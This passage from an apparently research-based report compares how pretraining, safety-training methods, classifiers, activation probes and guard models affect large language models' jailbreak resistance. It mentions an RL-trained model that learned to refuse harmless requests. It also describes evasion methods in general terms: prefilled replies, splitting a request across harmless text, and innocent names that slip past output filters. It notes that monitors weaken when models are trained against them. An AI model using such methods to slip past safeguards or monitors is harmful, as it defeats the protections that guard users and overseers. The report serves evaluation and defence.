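where $\mu$ is the average across developers, $D_d$ is the effect of the developer's methods and $R_{dr}$ is the chance deviation of that run. A test of a single run estimates only the sum of $D_d$ and $R_{dr}$. More prompts give a more precise estimate of the sum but do not help to divide it, which takes more than one model per developer.

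If large commercial models varied as much as these small ones, a gap of three or four points between two flagships could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the largest gaps, such as the one FAR.AI found between Grok 4.5 and the two models with no universal jailbreaks. The same two companies' older models had none either, so both companies would have had to be lucky twice. That argument is weaker if a company built both of its models on the same pretraining run, which outsiders usually can't check.

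Chance has a larger effect on comparisons that use a single attack, because an attack chosen for its success on one checkpoint will probably do somewhat worse on another. A large random sample of attacks, such as FAR.AI's 1,000, should average out much of this effect.

It is uncertain how well these numbers carry over to commercial models, which are far larger. The difference between same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The team had predicted a steady decline with size, but the first two figures are too close to tell apart, so the results show no clear trend to extend to larger models. Repeating the study at larger sizes would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each.

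The small models were also much easier to break than today's best-defended services. After correction for the judge's errors, they failed to refuse about 28% of the time. A service that fails on 1% of attempts cannot be three points better, so its failure rate probably varies by fewer percentage points by chance between training runs. The relative variation could still be large, and a model from a lucky run might fail half as often as one from an unlucky run.

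Refusal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense counts as jailbroken. When the team instead used WildGuard's label for harmful replies, the three correlations were 0.986, 0.836 and 0.803, so the pattern does not depend on counting refusals. Both measures still rely on the same automated judge.

### Pretraining data chosen for safety

The 25 data recipes differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, but none appears to have been designed to make a model safer. A developer who chose pretraining text with safety in mind might see a much larger effect.

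*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect. The researchers filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, rewrote some of it with safer context, turned harmful prompts into examples of refusal and tagged harmful passages. Together these changes lowered attack success rates from 38.8% to 8.4%, a far larger difference than the chance differences Chang and colleagues measured. But because the new data included refusals, some of the improvement may come from starting safety training early rather than from removing harmful text.

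Filtering alone may not be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using very small models and an invented set of medical facts. They treated text as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it, so text that started from a drug and described its side effects counted as harmless. After they removed the harmful text, one standard attack still succeeded 31% of the time, because the models could reverse what they had learned about side effects. Removing every mention of bad outcomes brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

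Li and colleagues got a better result by keeping the side-effect text and inserting short safety judgements throughout the training data. The attack then succeeded 8% of the time, and accuracy was 75%. They also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real web text with such judgements. It resisted attacks better than both a conventionally trained model and Maini and colleagues' model.

Filtering works best against requests that need specialist knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models of 6.9 billion parameters by removing documents related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one test of the missing knowledge, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on about 300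 million tokens of related text. But they could use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if the model can search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what models knew rather than whether they were willing to help. A filtered model might agree to a dangerous request and then give a useless answer. That reply would count as a successful attack under Chang and colleagues' refusal label, but probably not under FAR.AI's judge, which checked for the expected harmful content. Filtering could therefore improve a developer's position on one leaderboard and leave it unchanged on another.

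Filtering might also help explain why FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but the services blocked so many of those requests that the test can't show how much relevant knowledge the models had. Outsiders have little other evidence about filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, some leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

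### How pretraining affects later safety training

Pretraining data can also affect how well refusals survive later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) copied a partly pretrained model and finished pretraining each copy on a different 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web text and another got text about safety. Both then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusal, and afterward they refused harmful requests about equally often.

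The difference appeared in the next stage, when the team trained both copies to prefer better replies over worse ones. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. The safety text helped only if it came last, and the effect nearly disappeared when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the model's pretraining. The team repeated the later stages with three seeds but did not vary the final stretch of pretraining, so part of the 8-point difference could be chance. The tests used plain harmful requests, so they did not measure how well the copies resisted jailbreaks.

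Commercial developers' models also respond differently to the same later training. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on one set of harmless instructions had no obvious effect on the safety of Meta's Llama 3 but made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 much less safe. The two models differ in both their pretraining and their original safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the different results.

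Chang and colleagues separated them in one experiment. For three of their pretraining runs, they replaced the safety examples used in post-training with the same number from other public sources. Models from the same run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Nearly all of the drop came from prompts in one collection, WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those the team had replaced. On the other jailbreak prompts, the correlation was still 0.821.

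The new safety data also lowered the measured average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25%. The judge overcounted non-refusals more on the old models than on the new ones, so the true fall was smaller, perhaps from about 26% to 19%. Even a fall of about 7 points is several times the typical difference between two pretraining runs.

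## Safety training

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and it will often continue a harmful request with a helpful answer. Developers use safety training to change this, usually by combining several methods. Most of these methods can teach a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Their results differ more when an attacker disguises the request, because each method teaches the model to rely on different cues.

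### Fine-tuning on refusals

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals word by word. The developer also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

Refusals learned this way depend heavily on how the reply begins. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and has much less effect on later ones. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If a disguised request gets the model to open differently, its training does little to make it refuse later in the reply.

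In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models with short texts that sound like the start of a cooperative answer. These texts raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's prompt, and by 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the model's own reply, which some interfaces allow.

The model also has to detect that a request is harmful. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) argues that resisting jailbreaks depends on recognising a known risk in an unfamiliar form. Fine-tuning a model only on plain requests does not train it to do this.

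### Preference training and reinforcement learning

In preference training, the developer shows the model two replies to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right].$$

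Here $x$ is the request, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the better and worse replies, $\pi_0$ gives their probabilities before training, $\pi$ gives them now, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin depends only on how much the two probabilities have changed. If the probability of a refusal rises from one in a billion to one in a million and the harmful reply stays as likely as before, the margin grows, but the model still complies.

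Training scores can be a poor guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to teach a small Portuguese-language model refusals with DPO. In one attempt, the model reached near-perfect scores on the training pairs but refused none of 16 harmful requests held back for testing.

Preference training can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, two copies of a model lost 32.2 and 24.0 points of refusal during preference training. When they repeated the experiment with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, the losses were only 9.1 and 6.8 points. If a developer trains a model for general helpfulness after safety, the amount of resistance it loses could therefore depend on the preference data.

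In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training rewards the good ones. This trains the model on replies it would actually give, including bad ones, but it can also learn shortcuts to the reward. In early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only on harmful requests learned to refuse harmless ones too. The team fixed this by adding harmless and ambiguous requests and rewarding useful answers to them.

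### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual steps:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests and labels each with a safety category.
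2. A strong reasoning model receives each request together with the policy for its category, and writes out its reasoning and a reply.
3. A reward model removes the poor examples.
4. The developer fine-tunes the target model on the requests, reasoning and replies, but leaves out the policy text. The model has to learn to recall the rules for itself.
5. Reinforcement learning often follows.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that reasoning before replying seldom changed whether the open models it studied refused a request, although it ought to help with disguised requests by letting the model work out what the user is really asking. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity at the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% across four models. Once a model had written a fifth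 of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests. In three models, reasoning tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless requests, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it increased refusals of both. Reasoning changed how cautious the models were but did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. All four models are of moderate size, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial models.

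Training a model on another model's reasoning can also leave earlier unsafe behavior in place. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models on examples from stronger ones and found that the trained models' unsafe replies had internal representations close to those of the same models before this training. When the researchers generated eight replies to each request and kept the one least like the original model, the attack success rate fell by about 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test set, so the trained models could already produce safer replies.

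### Ranking instructions by source

Another method trains the model to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text from websites and tools. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted.

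A model trained to rank instructions by their source should resist a jailbreak that claims special authority, because the claim still comes from the user. Other jailbreaks are harder to cover because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, many do not conflict with any earlier instruction, so the model has nothing to rank above them. They deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether the training would generalize, and resistance to jailbreaks still improved by more than 30%. The model also refused more harmless requests.

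OpenAI has since applied the idea to a much stronger model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on very simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that forbids revealing a PIN and a user who tries to get it. A program could check each reply exactly, and an attacker model kept writing new messages against the latest version of the model being trained.

The team then paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks of this kind and let them adjust their attacks as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task the second time (an average of 52, compared with 33). The training also reduced unsafe replies to harmful requests, from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt included a written safety policy. However, an automated attacker trained against the finished model gradually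 got better at breaking it.

This kind of training protects best against attacks in low-ranking messages. The attacks that Timm and colleagues assembled for FAR.AI can also change the system prompt, which API customers can often write. A model that strongly favors higher-ranking messages might resist an attack in a user's message but give in to a similar one in the system prompt.

### One base model, several kinds of training

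Commercial models differ in too many ways to show which training method works best. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training each of three base models in three ways: on refusals, on refusals with written reasoning, and on preference pairs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of mostly disguised requests, WildJailbreak first and StrongREJECT second.

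| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Gemma 2 9B (Google) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 65.5% | 59.1% / 72.1% | 51.2% / 33.3% |
| Refusals | 47.8% / 34.3% | 44.2% / 31.0% | 35.3% / 7.4% |
| Refusals with reasoning | 45.3% / 6.7% | 38.6% / 7.9% | 36.6% / 4.3% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% / 1.2% | 3.4% / 0.0% | 18.8% / 3.8% |

Preference training gave the lowest attack success rates in every column, and adding reasoning helped much more on StrongREJECT than on WildJailbreak. After the same preference training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded about six times as often on Llama as on Gemma. The result of safety training therefore depends on the starting model, so two developers who use the same method could get very different results.

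Some of the resistance came from general caution. The preference-trained models refused 32% to 34% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gemma trained with reasoning refused under 1% of them, but failed on 38.6% of WildJailbreak prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of prompts for preference training because it needs pairs of replies, so part of its advantage in the comparison may come from the data. Their error margins also leave out chance differences between training runs.

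Kim and colleagues matched the conditions more closely, applying each method to the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model with the same prompts and amount of computing. Preference training did little for safety. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better overall than fine-tuning with reasoning, but fine-tuning with reasoning was better at resisting an attack that uses the model's weights to search for effective text. It was worse at resisting an attack in which another model rewrites the request.

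It is hard to say why the two studies disagree about preference training, because they used different starting models, data and versions of the method. Another result suggests that the starting model could account for much of the difference. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned several models on STAR-1, a public set of about 1,000 examples of safety reasoning. The training lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 26.5% to 71.7%. GPT-OSS-20B also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the new examples probably undid some of the caution that OpenAI had trained into it.

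### Li and colleagues' ranking of 32 open models

Li and colleagues tested 32 models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts and 56 jailbreak techniques, and made 4.6 million calls to the models. The safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were the models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model, Mistral's v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

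The ranking uses each model's worst result on each of five datasets across several attack settings, including prefilled replies, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A prefilled reply raised one of Seed-OSS's rates from 0.6% to 96.5%, so the model might be far safer than its rank suggests when served without allowing prefilled replies.

The three safest individual models all reason before they answer, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. Their comparisons of more closely matched models gave more mixed results. Alibaba trained reasoning and non-reasoning versions of two models from the same base, and the reasoning versions were generally easier to jailbreak, though they resisted prefilled replies better. The non-reasoning version of Mistral's Ministral 3 was safer than the reasoning version throughout.

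The team also tested ten models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Reasoning helped GPT-OSS, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air resist disguised requests, but it made most of Alibaba's Qwen3 models more vulnerable to them. Ri and colleagues used different prompts and a different judging procedure and found effects in the same direction for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on how the developer trained it.

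The scoring overstated how much reasoning increased unsafe replies. Li and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content, and they note that their judge sometimes flagged reasoning that led to a proper refusal. On one dataset, four models averaged 16.3% unsafe replies with reasoning and 9.3% without. Counting only the final answers lowered the rate with reasoning to 10.8% and the difference from 7 percentage points to 1.5.

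### Safety lost through distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek used it to teach R1's reasoning style to several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Li and colleagues found that the distilled models were generally less safe than the originals. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Its attack success rate on one dataset rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation when attack text was added to the end of the prompt.

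However, distillation made two of the five models more resistant to that same kind of attack. Some of the starting models had also never been instruction-trained, so they had fewer refusals to lose.

Distillation can make a model safer if the training examples show safe behavior, as they do in deliberative alignment. But a developer who trains another company's model on large amounts of mathematics and coding, without enough examples of refusal, can erase much of its safety training. The new model may then fail against attacks that the original resisted.

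### Why the ranking can't identify the cause

In this ranking, reasoning, release date and developer are closely linked. Just two developers released the three safest models, in August and September 2025, and both may have improved their safety data when they added reasoning. Newer models also tended to be safer within the same family. For example, Mistral's December 2025 model had an ASR 40.2% lower than its v0.3 model, which the study dates to 2023.

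No single factor explains all the results. Seed-OSS is recent and can reason, but it was among the most vulnerable. Gemma 3 27B does not reason but was among the five safest. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, was safer than three models released in the second half of 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that the families differ partly because some companies invest more in safety, but they acknowledge that the companies' safety data and methods are not directly comparable.

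Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is better evidence, because the developer and date stay the same. But it does not show how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without reasoning from the start.

### Different rules about what to refuse

Developers also forbid different things, so the same reply can break one company's rules and follow another's. The instructions Li and colleagues propose for judge models list politically sensitive topics and copyright violations among the types of unsafe content. Under those instructions, a model that answered a political question as its developer intended could count as jailbroken.

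A company can also change what it considers a good reply. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training: one was trained to refuse harmful requests, and the other to give as much help as it safely could. OpenAI used the first approach for o3 and the second for GPT-5 Thinking. A judge that only checked for refusals would count some of GPT-5 Thinking's safe partial answers as successful attacks.

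Different rules explain little of the gap FAR.AI found, because all four models refused nearly all of its requests when no jailbreak was used. Evaluators could run a similar check on any list by first sending each request without a jailbreak, then comparing jailbreaks only on the requests that every model refuses. They would need to report the other requests separately, or a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak would look safer than it is.

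### Familiar attacks

Many jailbreaks are public, and developers can train their models on them, so the same attack may be in one model's training data but not another's. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known prompts to work poorly because developers block them, so they mostly wrote new versions of the underlying techniques. This makes memorised wording less important, but one developer may still have trained its model on many variations of a technique when another had not.

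The ranking by Li and colleagues is more open to this problem because its prompts come from public datasets, one of them from 2023. Newer models may do better partly because their developers had more time to train on such prompts. Ri and colleagues avoided the standard datasets because the models they studied already had nearly perfect scores on them. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of harmful requests on their harder set, compared with 15.6% on one of Li and colleagues' datasets. Harder prompts and different judges could explain the difference even if the model had never trained on the public prompts, but the comparison shows that a model with a low compliance rate on a well-known dataset can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

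Chang and colleagues provide better evidence. When they replaced safety training data, which jailbreaks worked changed mainly on prompts from the collection whose examples they had removed.

Familiarity with public attacks protects a model because many attackers copy them, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle a new method. An evaluator could distinguish familiarity from broader resistance by comparing a public attack with a new version of it. Suppose the public version works on 2% of requests against developer A's model and 20% against developer B's. If the new version works on 30% and 32%, nearly all of A's advantage came from familiarity. If it works on 4% and 24%, A's training has generalised to the new version.

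The new version might be a stronger attack, so the evaluator should also try both versions on a model that cannot have trained on either, such as one released before the attack became public. If the versions are equally strong, they should succeed about equally often on that model. A technique invented after both developers had finished training would be a harder test, provided the evaluator kept it private until running the test.

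Developers can get the most direct evidence by leaving a type of attack out of training and testing on it afterward, as Wallace and colleagues did with jailbreaks. The test by Guo and colleagues provides similar evidence, because its human attackers could invent new approaches and still succeeded about two-thirds less often after the training. Outsiders can seldom run such tests on commercial models, because they would need to know which attacks the developer used in training. Kim and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers had not disclosed the details of their proprietary work on safety reasoning.

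## Classifiers and other safeguards around the model

Even well-trained models answer some disguised harmful requests, so developers add a classifier layer. Developers can change this layer separately, so a hosted service can become much harder or easier to jailbreak while its model stays the same.

### What each detector reads

An input filter reads the prompt before the model starts its reply. It is usually a small language model that scores the prompt for harmfulness, and the system blocks or diverts the request if the score passes a threshold. The filter can miss a harmful request that an attacker has scattered in pieces through a longer, harmless text, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

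An output filter checks the reply as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that estimates after every token how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply when the estimate gets too high. This filter doesn't receive the prompt, so the reply may look harmless if the attacker has told the model to use innocent names for dangerous materials.

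An exchange classifier closes part of that gap by reading the reply together with the prompt. It takes more compute because a larger model has to check every piece of the reply.

A reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers, which can reveal more than the answer does. The chain of thought is an imperfect signal, and it can get worse if the developer trains the model against the monitor. OpenAI also calls its safety reasoner, which reads replies, a reasoning monitor. The safety reasoner receives only what faster classifiers pass on, so it cannot catch anything they miss.

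An activation probe reads the numbers inside the model instead of text. In its simplest form, it calculates a weighted sum at each token and turns it into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} h_t + b).$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal activity at token $t$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed $h_t$, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small text classifier. But a probe depends on how the model represents the request. If a disguise causes the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, the probe may miss it.

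### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they called a constitution. A language model used the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, which the team translated, paraphrased and wrapped in known jailbreaks. They then trained an input filter and an output filter on these examples.

Anthropic tested a prototype classifier system by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, the prototype was far too restrictive to sell because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

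The team later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts with parts of the system removed:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input filter | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training looks nearly useless against these prompts, which the participants had written to get past a system that already included it. Many participants had also changed the meaning of the question to avoid the filters, which probably explains why even the model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer.

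A second version, which covered chemical weapons, was more practical. It lowered the success rate from 86% to under 5% on automated attacks that used techniques kept out of the training data. It refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai traffic and required 23.7% more computation.

During the prototype test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found this error. An outside evaluator would have seen only a successful attack and might have blamed the classifier.

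### Cheaper detectors

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried three newer designs. The first was a single exchange classifier. The second was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the third, an activation probe does the first check, and the system combines its score with the second classifier's. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier.

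The table counts a vulnerability as serious if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
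| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The version of the oldest design in the 2025 study added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, compared with about 1% for the newest design.

The evidence for better resistance is weaker because the counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

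Some attacks that get past a classifier also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to ordinary science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

Probes are especially attractive for cybersecurity, where a model may take hundreds of steps on one task and a second language model would have to read them all. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe, because the team trained it on about a million labelled passages and gave Kimi K3 only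 a written policy.

The probe also raised more false alarms than Kimi K3. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. On single cybersecurity questions, the probe flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones and Kimi K3 flagged 2.9%, but the probe caught slightly more of the harmful ones.

With 64 users at once, running the probe on the model's graphics processors reduced the service's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

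### When the model and the filter fail together

Suppose a model fails on 20% of attacks and the filter around it misses 5% of attacks. An attack succeeds only if both fail, so

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses, given that the model fails}).$$

If the two failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of the attacks that get past the model, just as it misses 5% of all attacks. The overall success rate is then $0.20 \times 0.05 = 1\%$.

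The failures could also overlap completely, so that every attack the filter misses also beats the model. Then 5% of all attacks succeed, five times as many, although neither the filter nor the model performs any worse on its own. The filter now misses a quarter of the attacks that beat the model. The success rate cannot go above 5% because the filter still stops the other 95% of attacks.

The model and a filter are likely to share some failures, since a disguise that fools the model may also fool the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The probe combined with the better text classifier also stopped more attacks than the two text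 classifiers combined. They compared only detectors, so their results do not show how often a probe fails on the attacks that beat the model.

An evaluator can measure the overlap by comparing attack success rates with and without the layer. The rate with the layer divided by the rate without it is roughly the share of attacks that the layer missed, out of those that would succeed without it.

| Test | Success without the layer | Success with it | Share missed |
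|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, participants' prompts | 14% | 0.5% | about 4% |
| Sharma and colleagues, automated chemical attacks | 86% | under 5% | under 6% |
| Alfano and colleagues, recorded cyber attacks | 8.27% | 0.56% | about 7% |
| OpenAI, its best automated cyber jailbreak | 83% | 10% | about 12% |

These layers stopped roughly nine in ten or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The rows can't be used to rank the developers, because the attacks and the definitions of success differ.

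The results in the last two rows also depend heavily on whether the attacker or the defender could respond to the other. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks from a program that had never faced the probe and so couldn't adapt to it. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe. OpenAI improved its safeguards after finding its jailbreak, and that attack's success rate fell from 10% to 0%. This shows that OpenAI fixed that attack, but it is little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new one.

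OpenAI reports that AISI's human experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. FAR.AI found none on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, but it used fixed attacks, while AISI's testers could adapt theirs. They also had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers.

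### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

Developers who don't build their own classifiers can use public guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Young's November 2025 paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly labeled 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

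Young suggests that some guard models had trained on the public prompts. That may be true, but the public and new sets also differ in other ways. All but ten of the new prompts were harmful, while the public set included hundreds of harmless conversations. A guard model that lets too much through would therefore do worse on the new set even if it had trained on neither. Many of the new prompts also presented a harmful request as business or research, which may be harder to detect.

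Whichever explanation is right, a developer who chose a guard model by its score on public prompts could have much weaker protection than expected, because none of the ten models labelled more than about half of the new prompts correctly. Two of them, including the IBM model, sometimes answered harmful requests instead of labelling them.

### What the four developers say they deploy

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the same two-step check for biology and chemistry as for cybersecurity. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches one of these subjects, and the safety reasoner examines those that do. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers that can pause a reply, but the smallest, Luna, does not. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

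The card also shows why testing the model alone can mislead. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous biology prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. It also answered more of the harmless ones, 98.9% compared with 91.7%. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. If a developer relies more on classifiers and lets the model refuse less, tests of the model alone may show a decline in safety even as the full service becomes harder to jailbreak.

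Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. They cover offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, and much of the biology that has both medical and military uses. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it could not yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous and did not want to delay the release.

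xAI, the developer of Grok that FAR.AI lists as SpaceXAI, describes a simpler system. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions input filters and a fixed system prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that xAI tested its input filters on single prompts seeking restricted chemical and biological knowledge. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the filter refused almost all direct requests of this kind, but the company listed real-time safety monitoring among measures it might still explore. For other subjects, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) calls training the model to refuse clearly criminal requests its "most basic safeguard".

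Google has been less open about Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks the engineers who added activation probes to versions of Gemini in public use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing the companies' safety reports, says Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. The post rates OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence as fairly good, and criticizes xAI for not explaining what its filters were or how well they worked.

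### Whether the published safeguards explain the domain gaps

The developers' documents fit part of the pattern that FAR.AI found, in which biology was the best-protected domain. Grok's documented filters cover biology but not cybersecurity, which matches the plain requests that Grok blocked before replying. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks in biology disappeared, but Timm and colleagues found about as many as before, or more, in the other four domains. A safeguard aimed at biology could explain this, although the weights also changed.

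Chemistry fits this explanation less well. xAI says its filter covers chemical knowledge, yet FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks in chemistry on Grok 4.5. The filter may cover fewer chemical topics than biological ones. xAI's tests with direct requests would not have shown how the filter handles disguised ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a different kind of exception, because OpenAI's card describes detectors only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for explosives or nuclear weapons either. The model's safety training may have stopped those attacks, or OpenAI may have other detectors that the card does not cover. Classifiers probably explain much of why a single service resists jailbreaks better on some topics than on others, but they are not the only reason that some developers do better across topics.

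### Replies from a different model

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Fable 5's place, and by August Opus 5 did. An evaluator who tested "Fable 5" in June and another who tested it in August could therefore have scored replies from different substitute models.

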